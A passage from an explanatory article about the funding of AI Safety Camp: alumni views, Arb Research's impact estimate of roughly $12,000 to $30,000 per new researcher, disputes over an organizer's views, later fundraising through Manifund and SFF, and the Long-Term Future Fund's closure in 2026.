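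Linsefors thought the list missed most of the camp's value, which came from what participants learned and did later. Ellen added that the organizers had never aimed to publish in selective journals. They wanted people on the edge of the field to learn by doing and find out whether they were suited to it. But he accepted that a relative fall in papers, grants and jobs from later editions would be a bad sign. This is a fair test if later participants are given as much time to find jobs as earlier ones had.

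Several alumni defended the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, found it less useful than MATS but thought it was about fifty times cheaper. Linsefors took him to mean cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed was about $50,000 for MATS. By her figures, the camp was 17 to 83 times cheaper, so his estimate is plausible. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, found the camp "somewhat useful" and thought it was probably good on balance.

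Hobbhahn, Barnett and Bushnaq all attended before the camp adopted the research-lead format, so they were praising camps that Habryka also rated well. Bushnaq also looked at the 2024 projects and was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than the projects in his own edition, which established mentors had proposed. This contradicts Habryka's impression, but Bushnaq only looked briefly.

Better evidence about the new format came a year later, on the camp's next fundraising page, Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Ariel Gil wrote that AI Standards Lab, where he worked, had begun as a camp project, and that without it he would probably have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. Marcel Mir joined the ninth edition after a law degree and was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Tristan Williams, a research lead, said two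 of his teammates had gone on to focus on AI safety. But Linsefors mentioned a participant in an earlier edition who regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere.

The same page lists $594,000 in later grants from SFF, Open Philanthropy and others to an eighth-edition project on policy for high-risk AI, over 40% of all the grants the camp lists for projects begun there. So the eighth edition, the first with research leads, produced the project that raised the most money. But Habryka had said that he liked a few of the teams, which is compatible with one big success among many projects. He and the organizers disagreed about whether the teams he liked justified funding the rest.

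### What a new researcher costs

The organizers hired Arb Research, a small consultancy, to measure the camp's impact. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The evaluators traced the careers of 101 participants from the fourth to sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, not counting their camp projects. After checking their earlier research experience, the evaluators counted eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. They also surveyed participants from all editions and received 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was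 pivotal for no one else, the rate across all participants would be only 1.6%.

Holton settled on a rate of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. He assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000:

| Yearly budget | At a 10% rate | At a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 runs between the two middle figures, so $30,000 is not an upper limit. At the 1.6% rate, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. That rate is probably too low, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on a few people.

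The evaluators compared the camp's cost with grants in the LTFF's own database for people to build their skills. Those grants averaged $53,000 a year, so the camp looked fairly cheap. Kidd objected that programs at different stages of a career are hard to compare, and Holton agreed. The evaluators did not judge the quality of anyone's research. Kwa thought this was a serious gap, because a few researchers probably produce most of the value.

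Kwa also pointed out that the assessment was not independent. The organizers paid Arb $10,000 and commented on a draft. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni of the camp, and the assessment presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Holton, the main evaluator, had no connection to the camp. Ellen wrote that he had wanted neutral research, but that all this was reason enough to take the result "with a grain of salt".

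The conflict of interest matters less than the choice of editions. The 7.9% comes from camps held between 2020 and 2022, before the research-lead format, and Habryka's doubts were about later camps, so even an independent version of the same study would not have addressed his doubts. Holton was interested in repeating the analysis with the much larger eighth edition. Linsefors expected a second report with interviews of the most successful alumni, but it does not seem to have come out.

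### Whether Ellen's views hurt the camp

Kwa also objected that Ellen kept sharing work by Forrest Landry, an outside researcher who argues that nobody can control AGI well enough to keep it safe. Kwa was 90% sure that Landry's work was not serious research. He said he did not mean this as an attack on Ellen's character, but he doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad.

Ellen replied that people were dismissing a new argument too quickly. SFF had given Landry $170,000, and Anders Sandberg, a long-time researcher on existential risk, had spent six hours discussing the argument. Ellen also admitted that he should not have shared some of the posts, because they were unpolished and explained the reasoning badly.

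Linsefors answered that most projects were in her stream and that she chose them herself. Bushnaq also disagreed with Ellen's technical views, but pointed out that Ellen had already held them in 2022, when the camp was excellent. This is a good reply to the claim that Ellen's views spoil the camp, but it is a little weaker than it looks because the mentors proposed the problems that year, while the organizers now decide which leads to accept.

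The argument resumed in January 2025, after Ellen published another appeal, *We don't want to post again* (2025). Habryka now said that Ellen's reasoning was his main objection to supporting the camp. He thought it was reasonable to campaign to stop AI, but that Ellen confidently made arguments that did not make sense, even after many hours of feedback from others. He had also heard from people close to the camp that it had got worse, and knew of several people who hesitated to join because of Ellen.

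Another organizer replied that Ellen had not accepted any project they would have rejected, and asked how the camp had got worse. Bushnaq had not heard such complaints, although he thought he was fairly close to the camps. Ellen wanted specific criticism of the argument, which he said Sandberg and two mathematicians were trying to put into mathematical form. Ellen's views had put Habryka himself off, but his reports about other people were secondhand and he didn't name his sources, so outsiders can't tell how common these complaints were.

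Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 but hesitated to give much more, partly because he thought the campaign to pause AI was polarizing. A year earlier, Barnett had worried that badly done advocacy could make people in AI safety look careless, and that newcomers might not realize how unusual Ellen's views were. Ellen answered that he had chosen projects with a narrow scope, and had accepted the one on Congress only on the condition that its lead found people experienced in policy communication.

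Chen also asked whether the camp's quality had fallen, as Habryka claimed, or whether it was just worse at raising money. Linsefors replied that Habryka's claim was one person's opinion, and that he had stopped supporting the camp just as money for AI safety became scarce. She expected most people to dislike most of the camp's projects but disagree about which were good, because the camp accepted many kinds. This could well be true, and asking several experienced researchers to rate the same projects would be a fairly easy way to check.

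Open Philanthropy had also turned the camp down. The head of the team responsible later said that the leaders' involvement in protests against AI had not been a factor.

### Smaller donors and SFF

The volunteer-run ninth edition had 130 participants in 26 projects. The organizers called it unfunded, although they still had $99,000 from SFF that they could spend only on stipends. By January 2024, Bushnaq had given €5,000, and five other donors had offered $7,000 on Manifund. The Manifund donors would get their money back unless the organizers raised $28,000 there.

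The organizers met their target after Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and raised $65,500. Other private donors gave $7,500, and SFF's speculation grantors, who can make small grants outside its main process, gave $30,000. SFF did not give the camp a main grant in that round. According to the organizers, the feedback was enthusiastic, but about 100 projects were competing for the money.

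| Edition | Size | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| 9, early 2024 | 130 participants, 26 projects | Volunteer organizers, SFF money for stipends |
| 10, early 2025 | 405 applications, 32 projects | $65,500 on Manifund, $30,000 from SFF speculation grantors, $7,500 from other donors |
| 11, early 2026 | 27 projects | $45,115 on Manifund, surplus from past camps |
| 12, planned | Not known | $90,000 sought on Manifund, with matching from SFF |

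For the eleventh edition, Ellen set a goal of $300,000, mostly for stipends. Linsefors considered stipends the least cost-effective part of the budget, and estimated that they were 76% of the full cost but not much more than 20% of the value. Ellen needed only $40,000 to run 25 projects, because the camp had about $21,000 left over from earlier editions. Together, the two sums would pay him and Robert Kralisch, who now ran the technical stream, $30,500 each. Linsefors took a break from organizing because she was tired of it, though she still thought the camp was great.

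Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* reports that the campaign raised $45,115 and that the edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects. By then, small donors were giving about as much per edition as the LTFF once had, but they gave late, and the organizers could not count on them. Ellen thought this hurt the camp because he could not plan the next edition without knowing whether he would have a salary.

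SFF returned with an offer to match donations for the twelfth edition until March 31, 2026. AI Safety Camp reported that up to $90,000 of the offer remained. It wrote that donors could bring in more for the camp because SFF would otherwise have kept the money for a while and then spent it elsewhere. Other matching offers are often misleading because the funder would have given the money anyway.

The organizers needed $126,000 for basic costs and wanted $180,000, which they would reach with $90,000 in donations plus the match. In late January, about six weeks before the campaign closed, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* showed no money raised. The organizers planned to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously, which might address some of Habryka's concerns. They also planned to start more projects to slow down AI development, which would probably appeal to some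 donors and put off others.

### The fund closes

The LTFF closed more than three years after its last known grant to the camp. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, announced the closure on August 11, 2026, in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that AI safety now had many other funders, and that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do. Some of the grants that excited him most had also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, so a new team should not inherit its name.

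According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The camp's five grants were about 0.7% of that amount. About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside a quarter for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and the rest for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had just started.

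If the camp applies to Lightcone Commons, Habryka may well evaluate it again. But his opinion wouldn't necessarily decide the outcome, because each funder on the platform chooses which evaluators to follow. The Transformative AI Fund has a new team and takes applications from anyone. EA Funds argued in the fund's launch announcement that the field already has many programs for developing people and far fewer for starting organizations. Ellen presents the camp as doing both and says its alumni have founded ten organizations, so he would probably do better to emphasize those organizations.
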